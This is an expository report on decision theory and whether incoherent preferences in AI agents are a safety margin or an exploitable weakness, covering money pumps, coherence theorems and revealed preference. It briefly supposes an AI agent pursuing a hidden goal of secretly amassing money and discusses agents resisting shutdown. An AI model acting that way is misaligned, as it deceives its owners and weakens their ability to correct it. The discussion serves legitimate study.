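# Whether incoherent choice in AI agents is a safety margin or an exploitable weakness

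## What coherent and incoherent choice mean

In decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, an agent is coherent if its choices all fit a single consistent scale of values. Economists and philosophers developed the idea with people in mind. It now also matters for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, because they buy goods, run software and move money, and nothing guarantees that their choices are coherent.

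Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent buy its steel from one of three suppliers, A, B and C. The agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices form a cycle, so a broker who notices can charge the agent a small fee for each switch from A to C, C to B, and B back to A, leaving it with the same supplier and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats vulnerability to it as a sign that the preferences themselves are irrational.

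Suppose the same agent also has a goal its owner doesn't know about, such as building up a secret reserve of money. If its circular choices extend to the things that goal requires, they will hinder that goal too. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the researcher Katja Grace compares a conflicted agent to two people who keep swapping the driver's seat and want to go to different places, so that they cover less ground in any direction than either would alone. The defect that lets a broker cheat the agent might therefore also make it a weaker adversary. Whether to repair that defect depends a good deal on what kind of incoherence it is and what kind of safety one hopes to get from it.

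### Preferences and the four axioms

In this report, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, inferred from choices rather than feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. The choice-based definition is convenient for AI because it leaves open whether a program judges anything. An agent is indifferent between two options when it ranks each at least as high as the other.

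The standard theory puts four conditions, called axioms, on an agent's preferences. Some of them concern lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance, such as an order with a 90% chance of arriving on time.

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The same holds for "ranks at least as high as".
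- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery over A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, it also ranks a given chance of A at least as high as the same chance of B, provided the remaining probability goes to the same third outcome in both cases.

Some people think continuity is too strong, because it implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. The usual reply is that people do take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

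In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximising expected utility. That means one can attach a number *u*, the utility, to every outcome, score each lottery by the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities, and find that the agent always ranks lotteries by that score:

EU(lottery) = p₁·u(outcome 1) + p₂·u(outcome 2) + …

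The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. We can use this number to predict other choices. The traveller should choose Bangkok over a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 0.6, but should take the lottery if the chance is 90%. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam were set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have utility 4 and every choice would stay the same.

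Choices are "coherent" in this technical sense if they can be represented in that way, and many sensible people make choices that can't be. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the 1950s. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
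| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and also prefer L3 to L4. If $0 has utility 0, the preference for L2 requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500), and the preference for L3 requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. Together, the two preferences violate independence. Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery one picks, so they ought not to affect the choice, but they do affect the choices of people with these preferences.

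Two limits on the theorem matter for AI. The first is that it shows only that a coherent agent's choices can be described as maximising utility. It does not show that the agent computes utilities internally, or that an agent which breaks an axiom will lose anything, which takes a separate argument. The second is that any behaviour counts as coherent if outcomes are described finely enough. AI Impacts, crediting the researcher Rohin Shah, points out that any history of behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that scores that history above all others. The steel buyer's choices would be coherent if "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" counted as different outcomes. Calling the buyer incoherent therefore assumes that steel from A is the same good whatever else was on offer. That is reasonable for steel, but less obviously so where the alternatives change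 what a choice means.

### Four things called incoherence

The steel buyer has cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. Even a careful buyer could form such a cycle by comparing A with B on price, B with C on delivery speed, and C with A on quality, because that feature stands out most in each pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of cars that differ in speed, safety and beauty. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why transitivity should hold in that case. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with.

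Preference gaps, by contrast, violate completeness. A preference gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists after a small improvement to either one, whereas indifference would not persist. If the buyer picks A and B each about half the time over a hundred trials, it may be indifferent or may have a preference gap. To find out which, we can take 1% off A's price and call the cheaper offer A+. If the buyer is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A, transitivity requires it to prefer A+ to B, so it should no longer choose evenly between them. If it takes A+ over A every time but still chooses evenly between A+ and B, it has a preference gap.

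Philosophers know this as the small-improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, a person compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist and finds neither better, even when the legal career is slightly improved. Critics reply that one of the ordinary relations (better, worse, equal) might still hold between the two careers, but that it is vague or unknown which one. Choice data raise a similar problem. A buyer with a complete ranking but very noisy comparisons between unlike suppliers might go from choosing A 50% of the time to 51% when A's price drops, and a hundred trials would not reveal the shift. The test therefore needs many repetitions and improvements of several sizes.

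The pattern of an agent's choices over A, A+ and B can distinguish a preference from an arbitrary pick, which a single forced choice cannot do. This also answers the objection that a machine's preferences must be complete, without gaps, if preferences are dispositions to choose and the machine must always choose something.

Researchers who study language models, the text-producing systems on which most current AI agents run, use some of these words and tools differently. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) improve an option that a model already prefers and check whether the model still prefers it. A failure on this test suggests a violation of transitivity but isn't evidence about gaps. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" to mean that a model chooses only from the options offered, so a model asked to choose A or B puts no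 probability on any other reply.

Choices can also vary at random, or with the wording of the question. An agent that picks whichever supplier is listed first has no real preference between suppliers. Random variation is harder to classify because it may hide a coherent ranking. The usual statistical models give each option a fixed score, add fresh noise at every comparison, and select the option with the higher total. Under these models, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time.

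Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use violations of this rule to separate noise from structure. In one of their cases, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They propose that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. This can produce a cycle, as in the voting paradox. If an agent follows A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third and C > A > B the rest, every choice follows a consistent ranking, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in two thirds of trials each.

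The last kind concerns beliefs. Suppose the buyer assigns a 60% chance to a shipment arriving on time and a 50% chance to it arriving late. By its own figures, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the shipment is on time, and 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it is late. Anyone who sells it both tickets takes in $1.10 and pays out $1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee it a loss. An agent can have this fault even if it ranks outcomes flawlessly, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not cover it because the theorem takes the probabilities as given.

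Some machine-learning papers use "incoherence" differently, to mean the variance share of error, which is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. A model can score low on this measure and still have cyclic preferences if they form the same cycle in every run.

### Two meanings of "less dangerous"

Someone who calls an incoherent AI less dangerous may mean that it is less able to do harm, because it wastes effort, undoes its own work, and carries out long plans less reliably. Or they may mean that people can stop or correct it more easily. An AI can have either property without the other. The circling steel buyer could be very bad at planning and still block every attempt to switch it off, and a highly capable agent could stop as soon as its owner asked.

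Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the second property in terms of the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad limits the first two conditions to particular circumstances, since people may not want every agent to stop in every situation. Without the competence condition, the problem would be trivial, because a program that did nothing would qualify. Corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015, is an older and broader term. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

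Reducing an agent's ability also makes it less useful. A buyer too incoherent to pursue a hidden goal is probably too incoherent to buy steel well, unless the incoherence affects only the hidden goal. Making an agent easier to correct need not reduce its performance as much, though Thorstad argues that existing technical proposals for doing so reduce it considerably. An agent is also not necessarily easier for its owner to control just because outsiders can manipulate it with a clever series of offers.

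### Whose preferences a language model shows

Researchers infer a language model's preferences by giving it the same two options many times and counting its answers, or by looking at the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. They disagree about whether those answers reveal anything stable. Ajayi and colleagues describe one camp that sees language models as text generators that can play any number of characters and have no fixed values. Another camp finds that models do have values, which become more consistent as the models get larger.

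The character a model is playing affects what it prefers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks, first as its usual helpful assistant and then under instructions to be evil. The two sets of preferences were weakly opposed (correlation −0.146). Yet a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity, fitted only to the assistant's choices, predicted the evil character's choices with a correlation of +0.243. This shows that the two characters share some of the machinery for forming preferences, even though their preferences differ.

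Philosophers disagree about which entity makes an AI agent's choices. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey the candidates, which include the model as an abstract object, the hardware running it, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the persona. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes what he calls quasi-desires to an entity tied to a single conversational thread. Jonathan Birch holds that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) reject this view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

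A money pump needs one chooser to make several trades in a row, but most measurements of language models pool answers from thousands of separate conversations. If preferences are consistent within each conversation and cyclic only in the pooled answers, a broker may find nothing to exploit in a single conversation. The broker may still be able to extract a great deal by opening a new conversation for every trade, if all the conversations draw on the same company account.

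## The argument that incoherent agents can be exploited

A money pump needs a single chooser, so assume that one agent handles all of the steel buyer's trades. It prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $1 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with a contract from C and $100 in its account. A broker offers to replace C with B for $1, then B with A for another $1, then A with C for another $1. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with a contract from C again, but only $97. After 33 such rounds, it would have $1 left.

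The agent would rather have C and $100 than C and $97, and it could have kept the $100 by refusing every offer. It has followed a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another that was available. Gustafsson opens with the original example from 1955, in which a dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts. The professor ends up with the first contract again and has lost $60.

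### Agents that look ahead

The agent in this example is myopic, meaning that it judges each offer as if no other would follow. Suppose instead that it knows the broker's whole plan, and that the broker leaves after any refusal. It can then use backward induction, reasoning backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, it would hold A and $98, and it would pay $1 for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to C and $97, while refusing it would leave the agent with B and $99. It prefers B to C, so it would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between C with $100 and B with $99. The agent accepts that offer and refuses the next, so the pump stops after a single $1 payment for something the agent wanted.

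Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump. He holds that a convincing pump must work on an agent that knows everything the broker knows, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. *Money Pump with Foresight*, by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, describes a pump that works on such agents because the broker is persistent. In Gustafsson's version of this type of pump, the broker repeats any offer that the agent rejects, up to three offers in all, and backward induction leads the agent to accept every one. The weak point is the assumption that the agent would still trust its later choices after making an irrational one.

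Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later devised a version, the Upfront Money Pump, that avoids this assumption. The agent now starts with A, and the broker asks for the money first.

| Offer | What the broker proposes | What happens if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep A, pay $1, and receive no more offers | Offer 2 follows |
| 2 | Swap A for B, free of charge | Offer 3 follows |
| 3 | Swap A for C, free of charge | The agent keeps A and pays nothing |

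At offer 3, the agent would choose C over A. It knows this at offer 2, so there it would be choosing between B now and C later, and it would take B. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to B. The agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so it pays $1 for A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Because its first rational choice ends the dealings, the argument requires no assumption about how it would behave after a mistake.

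A myopic agent would lose nothing to the upfront pump. It would refuse offer 1 because A is better than A minus a dollar, refuse offer 2 because it prefers A to B, and accept offer 3. Such an agent is vulnerable to the standard pump instead, while the upfront pump exploits agents that plan ahead. A broker must therefore know how the agent reasons as well as what it prefers.

Gustafsson extends the upfront pump to cycles of any length. If the agent's preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny, it can lose more than $1,000,000 over a longer series of offers.

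An agent could defend itself by following a rule against any step that might lead, through later permissible choices, to an outcome it would never pick from the full menu. It would then refuse offer 1, since it would never pick A minus $1 while A was on the menu. Gustafsson replies that the reasoning in favour of paying still applies to this agent. The philosopher Arif Ahmed points out that the agent still keeps its money. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because *Money-Pump Arguments* asks whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict what an AI will lose. Gustafsson also constructs a more elaborate pump, using lotteries over all three options, that takes money even from agents that follow the rule.

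### Agents that keep to a plan

A resolute agent would decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then do so. The first two are easy to refuse if the agent is certain to refuse offer 3, because refusing offer 2 gives it A instead of B, refusing offer 1 gives it A instead of A minus $1, and it prefers A both times. Offer 3 is hard to refuse because the agent must keep A although it strictly prefers C and no later offer depends on what it does.

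Gustafsson argues that choosing against one's own overall preference is irrational. A defender of resolute choice might answer that the plan has served the agent well, because without it the agent would have paid. Gustafsson responds that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it at offer 3. By then, the only alternative to keeping A is C, which the agent prefers.

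There are other ways to be resolute. The agent could revise its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it stops wanting C. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, since the agent escapes only by giving up its cyclic preferences. The agent could also make itself unable to accept later offers, but the original problem does not include that option, which might have drawbacks of its own. Or it could care about sticking to plans for their own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

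These replies are more convincing as claims about rationality than as predictions about software. An engineer can program an agent in advance to refuse a whole class of offers, and the agent will keep its money even if its choice at offer 3 is irrational. However, an agent that keeps A when offered C is not acting on a preference for C over A. If preferences are dispositions to choose, an agent that avoided every pump this way would have cyclic preferences only in situations where they cost it no money.

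### Fees that are too small to charge

All of these pumps assume that the agent will pay something to get what it prefers. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent that prefers A to B but would not pay even $1 to swap B for A. The broker can try a smaller price, such as a small chance of having to pay $1. However, that chance has to be generated by a physical process, and some probabilities are too low for any number of coin flips to produce. An agent whose preferences were weaker than the smallest chargeable fee would go round the cycle any number of times without losing any money.

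Gustafsson assumes that a strict preference always comes with some margin, however slight. For agents that care only about whole units of something, Gustafsson uses the same kind of lottery. With the lottery, the broker gets paid only some of the time but still risks nothing. A payment of any size is enough for Gustafsson's purpose, because exploitability itself is the sign of irrationality.

The amount matters more in practice. An agent that accepts a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 at each swap would have to complete the three-swap cycle about 333 million times before its expected loss reached $1. As *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* concedes, such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C. The objection therefore applies only to agents whose cyclic preferences are too weak to matter much, either to a broker or to anyone hoping that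 incoherence will hold back a dangerous AI.

### From cycles to expected utility

Cyclic preferences violate only one of the four axioms. Showing that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is exploitable would require a money pump for each of the other three.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how someone with the Allais preferences, which violate independence, can be exploited. The prizes depend on a two-digit number drawn at random from 00 to 99. Gamble A pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and gamble B pays $5 million on 91 to 99. Most people prefer B. But if they learned that the first digit was a 9, most would prefer A, which would then pay $1 million for certain, to B, which would pay $5 million with a 90% chance. Someone with both preferences who starts with A will pay a cent to switch to B before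 the draw. If the first digit is a 9, this person will pay another cent to switch back to A. If it isn't, both gambles pay nothing and the person has still lost the first cent.

An agent with foresight would see that it would switch back, so it would not pay the first cent. Gustafsson has a money pump for this agent too. On the same figures, the agent starts with B, and the broker offers to leave in return for a cent. If the agent refuses and the first digit is a 9, the broker will offer A in exchange for B, and the agent knows it will accept. Refusing therefore amounts to holding A. Before the draw, the agent prefers B to A, so it pays a cent to keep a gamble it already owned.

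The argument is harder to make for continuity. Bales (2023) observes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has produced a money pump for it. The closest thing is a case in Gustafsson's book, in which an agent prefers A to B and B to C but will never accept any risk of C for the sake of A. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same to remove a 0.01% risk or a far smaller one. The agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss, because each penny lowers its risk of C, though paying may look foolish when the risk is so small.

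Some pumps also depend on others. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the stronger forms of independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, though the argument against cycles does not. Completeness needs its own pump, and philosophers dispute that pump because an agent with a preference gap can go through it without being forced to lose.

### The argument about AI

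Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety have used the same material to make a prediction:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility.

In a talk on the site Self-Aware Systems (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs will converge on the same small class of rational economic agents, whether they start out as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem-provers. He reasoned that they will try to remove their irrationalities and vulnerabilities as they improve themselves.

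Yudkowsky developed the first premise in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which argues that incoherence is wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In one of its examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Training nurses in hygiene would cost $10,000 and save an expected 100 lives, while a liver transplant would cost $1,000,000 and save one. If the administrator paid for the transplant and turned down the training, the same money could have saved more people. An administrator who makes every such improvement will act as if each life had a consistent price, though complications arise when an option is too large for the remaining budget. Yudkowsky presents this as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility.

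Three mechanisms might make the second premise true. The first is self-modification. In Yudkowsky's version of the cycle, an agent pays $50 for each of three taxi rides, from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. After spending $150 to end up where it began, it may notice the waste and change itself. According to AI Impacts, this requires that the agent can detect the inconsistency, that the likely loss is large enough to make the problem a priority, that the agent treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and that it can alter its own preferences. The third condition may not hold, because the agent regarded each ride as an improvement and so might conclude that losing $150 was a good thing.

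Training can also make agents more coherent, even if they never notice their own incoherence. Programmers don't want to pay for circular taxi rides, and a training process that rewards good results will tend to favour agents that avoid them. Bales adds that developers keep and improve their most capable systems and drop the rest, and that AI systems may increasingly help train their successors.

The third mechanism is competition. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of self-copying machines, some of which keep undoing their own work. The consistent machines more reliably reach the conditions they need and leave more copies. Once the consistent machines are common, the inconsistent ones face greater pressure, because they face rivals that can profit from their mistakes as well as bad luck.

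Yudkowsky's own claim is more modest than the three-step argument. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so in his Arbital article he predicts only that people will be unable to identify any large inconsistency in a highly optimised agent in advance. If people can find one easily, the agent or its makers can find it too, and can remove it if it does enough damage. He allows for exceptions, since an inconsistency might do no damage, or a developer might build a powerful system by running known algorithms on a great deal of computing power and then prevent it from modifying itself. He concludes that if safety somehow required an incoherent agent, building one might be possible, though difficult. Anyone who proposes incoherence as a safety measure must therefore explain what will protect it from training and from the agent itself.

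Others doubt that these mechanisms lead agents to maximize expected utility at all. *AI prediction case study 5* points to Omohundro's key assumption that AIs will want to restate their goals as a utility function, and notes that some people have no desire to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that humans and other animals lack this kind of coherence and that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is unlikely to produce it.

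### Whether there are any coherence theorems

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the first premise by examining the theorems cited to support it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, and neither are the similar results of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments concern both losses and preferences, but they rest on substantive assumptions, such as Gustafsson's claim that a resolute agent is irrational. Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that agents which don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

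The best candidate is the Complete Class Theorem, which concerns policies, or rules for choosing actions based on observations. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a chance above zero. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent whose preferences are neither.

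Yudkowsky replied in the comments that two money pumps could supply the missing assumptions. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each swap in a series that returns it to the good it started with. An agent with no preference between two goods will let a broker swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump. Yudkowsky argued that these pumps, combined with the Complete Class Theorem, yield at least one coherence theorem.

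Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cyclic preferences, which is weaker than requiring transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preference gap between A and C. Its preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Another participant proposed a way to exploit this agent. Given a choice between A and C, it will sometimes take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up two pennies poorer than if it had taken A immediately. But an agent with foresight would see that choosing C leads to A minus two pennies, and would choose A. Thornley answered the second pump by arguing that an agent with preference gaps can always avoid loss by taking account of the options it has already turned down.

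Part of this dispute was about what counts as a coherence theorem. One participant offered a small theorem that derives a form of consistency from the absence of money pumps. Let *f*(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from x to y. Suppose that no series of moves that ends where it began has a positive total price. Then whenever *f*(x, y) and *f*(y, z) are both positive, *f*(z, x) must be negative. The steel buyer breaks this rule because it pays $1 for each of its three moves. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it establishes only the absence of cycles. It also tacitly assumes completeness, since *f* assigns a price to every pair of options.

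Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but undominated. He compared Thornley's case to a rock, which avoids domination only because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock fits a complete ranking in which everything ties, whereas an agent could have a preference gap however capable it was. Another participant thought an agent with one gap would barely differ from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but said an agent with many gaps might behave quite differently.

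Thornley is right that the first premise is not a theorem, and the omission matters because completeness is the most doubtful assumption. But the objection does not show that the steel buyer is safe from exploitation, because the buyer's preferences contain a cycle.

### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

Bales examines the rest of the argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to humans'. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour. Bales mainly disputes the second premise, arguing that developers will put great effort into making such systems competent, but it does not follow that they will make them immune to money pumps.

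Bales offers two points as suggestive only. First, some successful institutions are exploitable in principle. Company boards operate in highly competitive markets, yet they vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every director is consistent. Presumably the danger is small or majority voting has advantages that make up for it. Second, there is evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because a more intelligent creature has more detailed preferences and so more ways to be inconsistent.

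Bales is more concerned with whether immunity to money pumps is worth the effort. A pump harms an agent only if a broker knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Coherent agents are also vulnerable to fraud, threats and better-informed investors, so a determined adversary could use one of those methods instead. Pursuing coherence also takes effort away from other tasks, such as understanding the stock market, and exact expected-utility maximisation is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world.

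An AI with cyclic preferences would face a further problem if it designed its own successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it would have to drop one of its own. Suppose it prefers C to A and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though the designer considers A worse.

Bales concludes that the costs of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. This judgement depends on how often an agent meets people who can exploit it. Human institutions rarely face a broker who can inspect their preferences and make thousands of offers a day. Bales acknowledges that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find it easier to exploit the AI in some ways, which would make immunity more valuable.

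Even if the argument is sound, we might learn little from it, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales suggests that the conclusion becomes informative only if we also know roughly what kinds of utility functions advanced AIs will have. For example, an AI that valued winning chess games without limit, anywhere and at any time, would probably also want to survive and acquire resources. But that prediction may come mostly from knowing the AI's goals rather than from the argument about coherence. That leaves a weaker prediction, that the pressures of development will push AI towards approximate expected-utility maximisation, especially in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk.

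Rohin Shah had argued that coherence implies nothing about how an AI will act. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the relevant question is which behaviours coherence makes more likely, and that an agent with conflicting preferences can still look coherent from outside. In one example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function would rank that sequence first. But if the program only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, then it and its makers have a reason to change it.

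Grace expects such changes to make an agent more effective at pursuing roughly the goals it already had. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an entirely new desire. It will waste less and act more consistently. Grace therefore thinks pressure towards coherence is, at least weakly, pressure towards danger, so removing a flaw that brokers can exploit doesn't automatically make an agent safer.

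Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and choose inconsistently in the Allais problem, for example. This is limited evidence about AI, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans a very long time to learn, and the pressure on any agent depends on how easily it or its makers can change its preferences.

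## The argument that AI should be trained to choose coherently

If the argument about exploitation is right, market pressure will make AI agents more coherent whether or not anyone intends it. Some researchers want developers to train for coherence deliberately, because people cannot rely on an agent whose choices are inconsistent.

### The trust argument

Ajayi and colleagues set two conditions for trusting an autonomous agent, human or artificial. Its values must be reasonable, meaning within the range that a pluralistic society can accept, and they must be coherent. An agent could choose acceptably in every case anyone had checked and still fail the second condition, in which case those choices would give no clue to what it would do next. They conclude that an agent probably needs coherent values to act safely in situations unlike those in its training.

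Suppose the manufacturer tests whether its steel-buying agent will leave its usual supplier for a mill that charges 5% less but has a poor safety record, and the agent refuses. The manufacturer would like to infer that the agent would also refuse the same discount from a second mill with an even worse record. Transitivity supports that inference if the agent prefers the usual supplier to the first mill and the first mill to the second. Without transitivity, the manufacturer has to test the second mill separately, and it can't test every mill in advance.

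An agent's choices can take much less testing if they are coherent. Twenty suppliers, for example, form 190 pairs. If the agent ranks the suppliers strictly from best to worst, testing the 19 pairs of neighbours in the ranking is enough to establish its choice in all 190. If transitivity might fail anywhere, each pair needs its own test.

However, incoherent agents can be predictable. A buyer that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A is perfectly predictable as long as it is offered only those three pairs. The manufacturer also cannot predict how a coherent agent will treat a twenty-first supplier without knowing which features of a supplier the agent cares about. The trust argument therefore supports coherence as one requirement among several, which is also how Ajayi and colleagues present it.

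They suggest using their coherence test as a reward signal in training. But the test requires someone to decide beforehand which of two versions of an outcome is better, and in their experiment other language models helped make that judgement. A proposal from economics avoids this step.

### Scoring choices without an answer key

Most training signals for language models come from human ratings or known correct answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes checking a model's answers against each other instead. A developer generates many artificial choice problems, has the model answer them, and computes a penalty for inconsistency. The developer can publish the penalty as a score or add it to the training loss.

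The proposal relies on representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is one, but it covers every conceivable comparison, and no finite set of choices can test an axiom such as continuity. Andrews therefore uses theorems about finite records of choices. Because these theorems hold in both directions, a model whose recorded answers satisfy the axioms has passed every test for that type of rationality that can be run on those answers.

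One of these theorems concerns purchases. An agent reveals a preference for one bundle of goods over another if it buys the first when it could have afforded the second. If X is revealed preferred to Y and Y to Z, then X also counts as revealed preferred to Z. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, requires that if X is revealed preferred to Y, the agent never buys Y when X costs strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the agent could have been maximising a continuous, increasing and concave utility function.

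Suppose the agent buys two products, steel sheet and steel bar. The prices below are in thousands of dollars per tonne.

| | Sheet price | Bar price | Agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2 | 1 | 4 t sheet, 2 t bar | 10 | 8 |
| April | 1 | 2 | 2 t sheet, 4 t bar | 10 | 8 |

In March, the agent chose the first bundle although the second was cheaper, so it revealed a preference for the first. In April, it revealed the opposite preference. If its needs did not change, the purchases violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), and no utility function that values extra steel can explain both.

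The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such a violation is. The calculation multiplies every budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1, and counts a purchase as evidence of a preference only over bundles that the reduced budget would cover. The index is the largest *e* at which the record satisfies GARP. At *e* = 0.9, each budget shrinks to 9, which is still more than the other bundle's cost of 8, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8, each budget is exactly 8, so neither alternative is strictly cheaper than the budget and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, and Andrews's penalty, which is one minus the index, is 0.2.

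A money pump index measures how much money a broker could extract from an agent. Suppose a broker has 4 tonnes of sheet and 2 of bar. In March, the broker sells them to the agent for 10 and buys the April bundle on the market for 8. In April, the broker sells that bundle to the agent for 10 and replaces its original stock for 8. The broker ends with the same stock and a profit of 4, which is a fifth of the 20 that the agent spent. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example of the same form and note that the buyer could have saved this money by making its purchases in the opposite order. The agent pays only the market price throughout, so the broker collects money that the agent would have wasted anyway.

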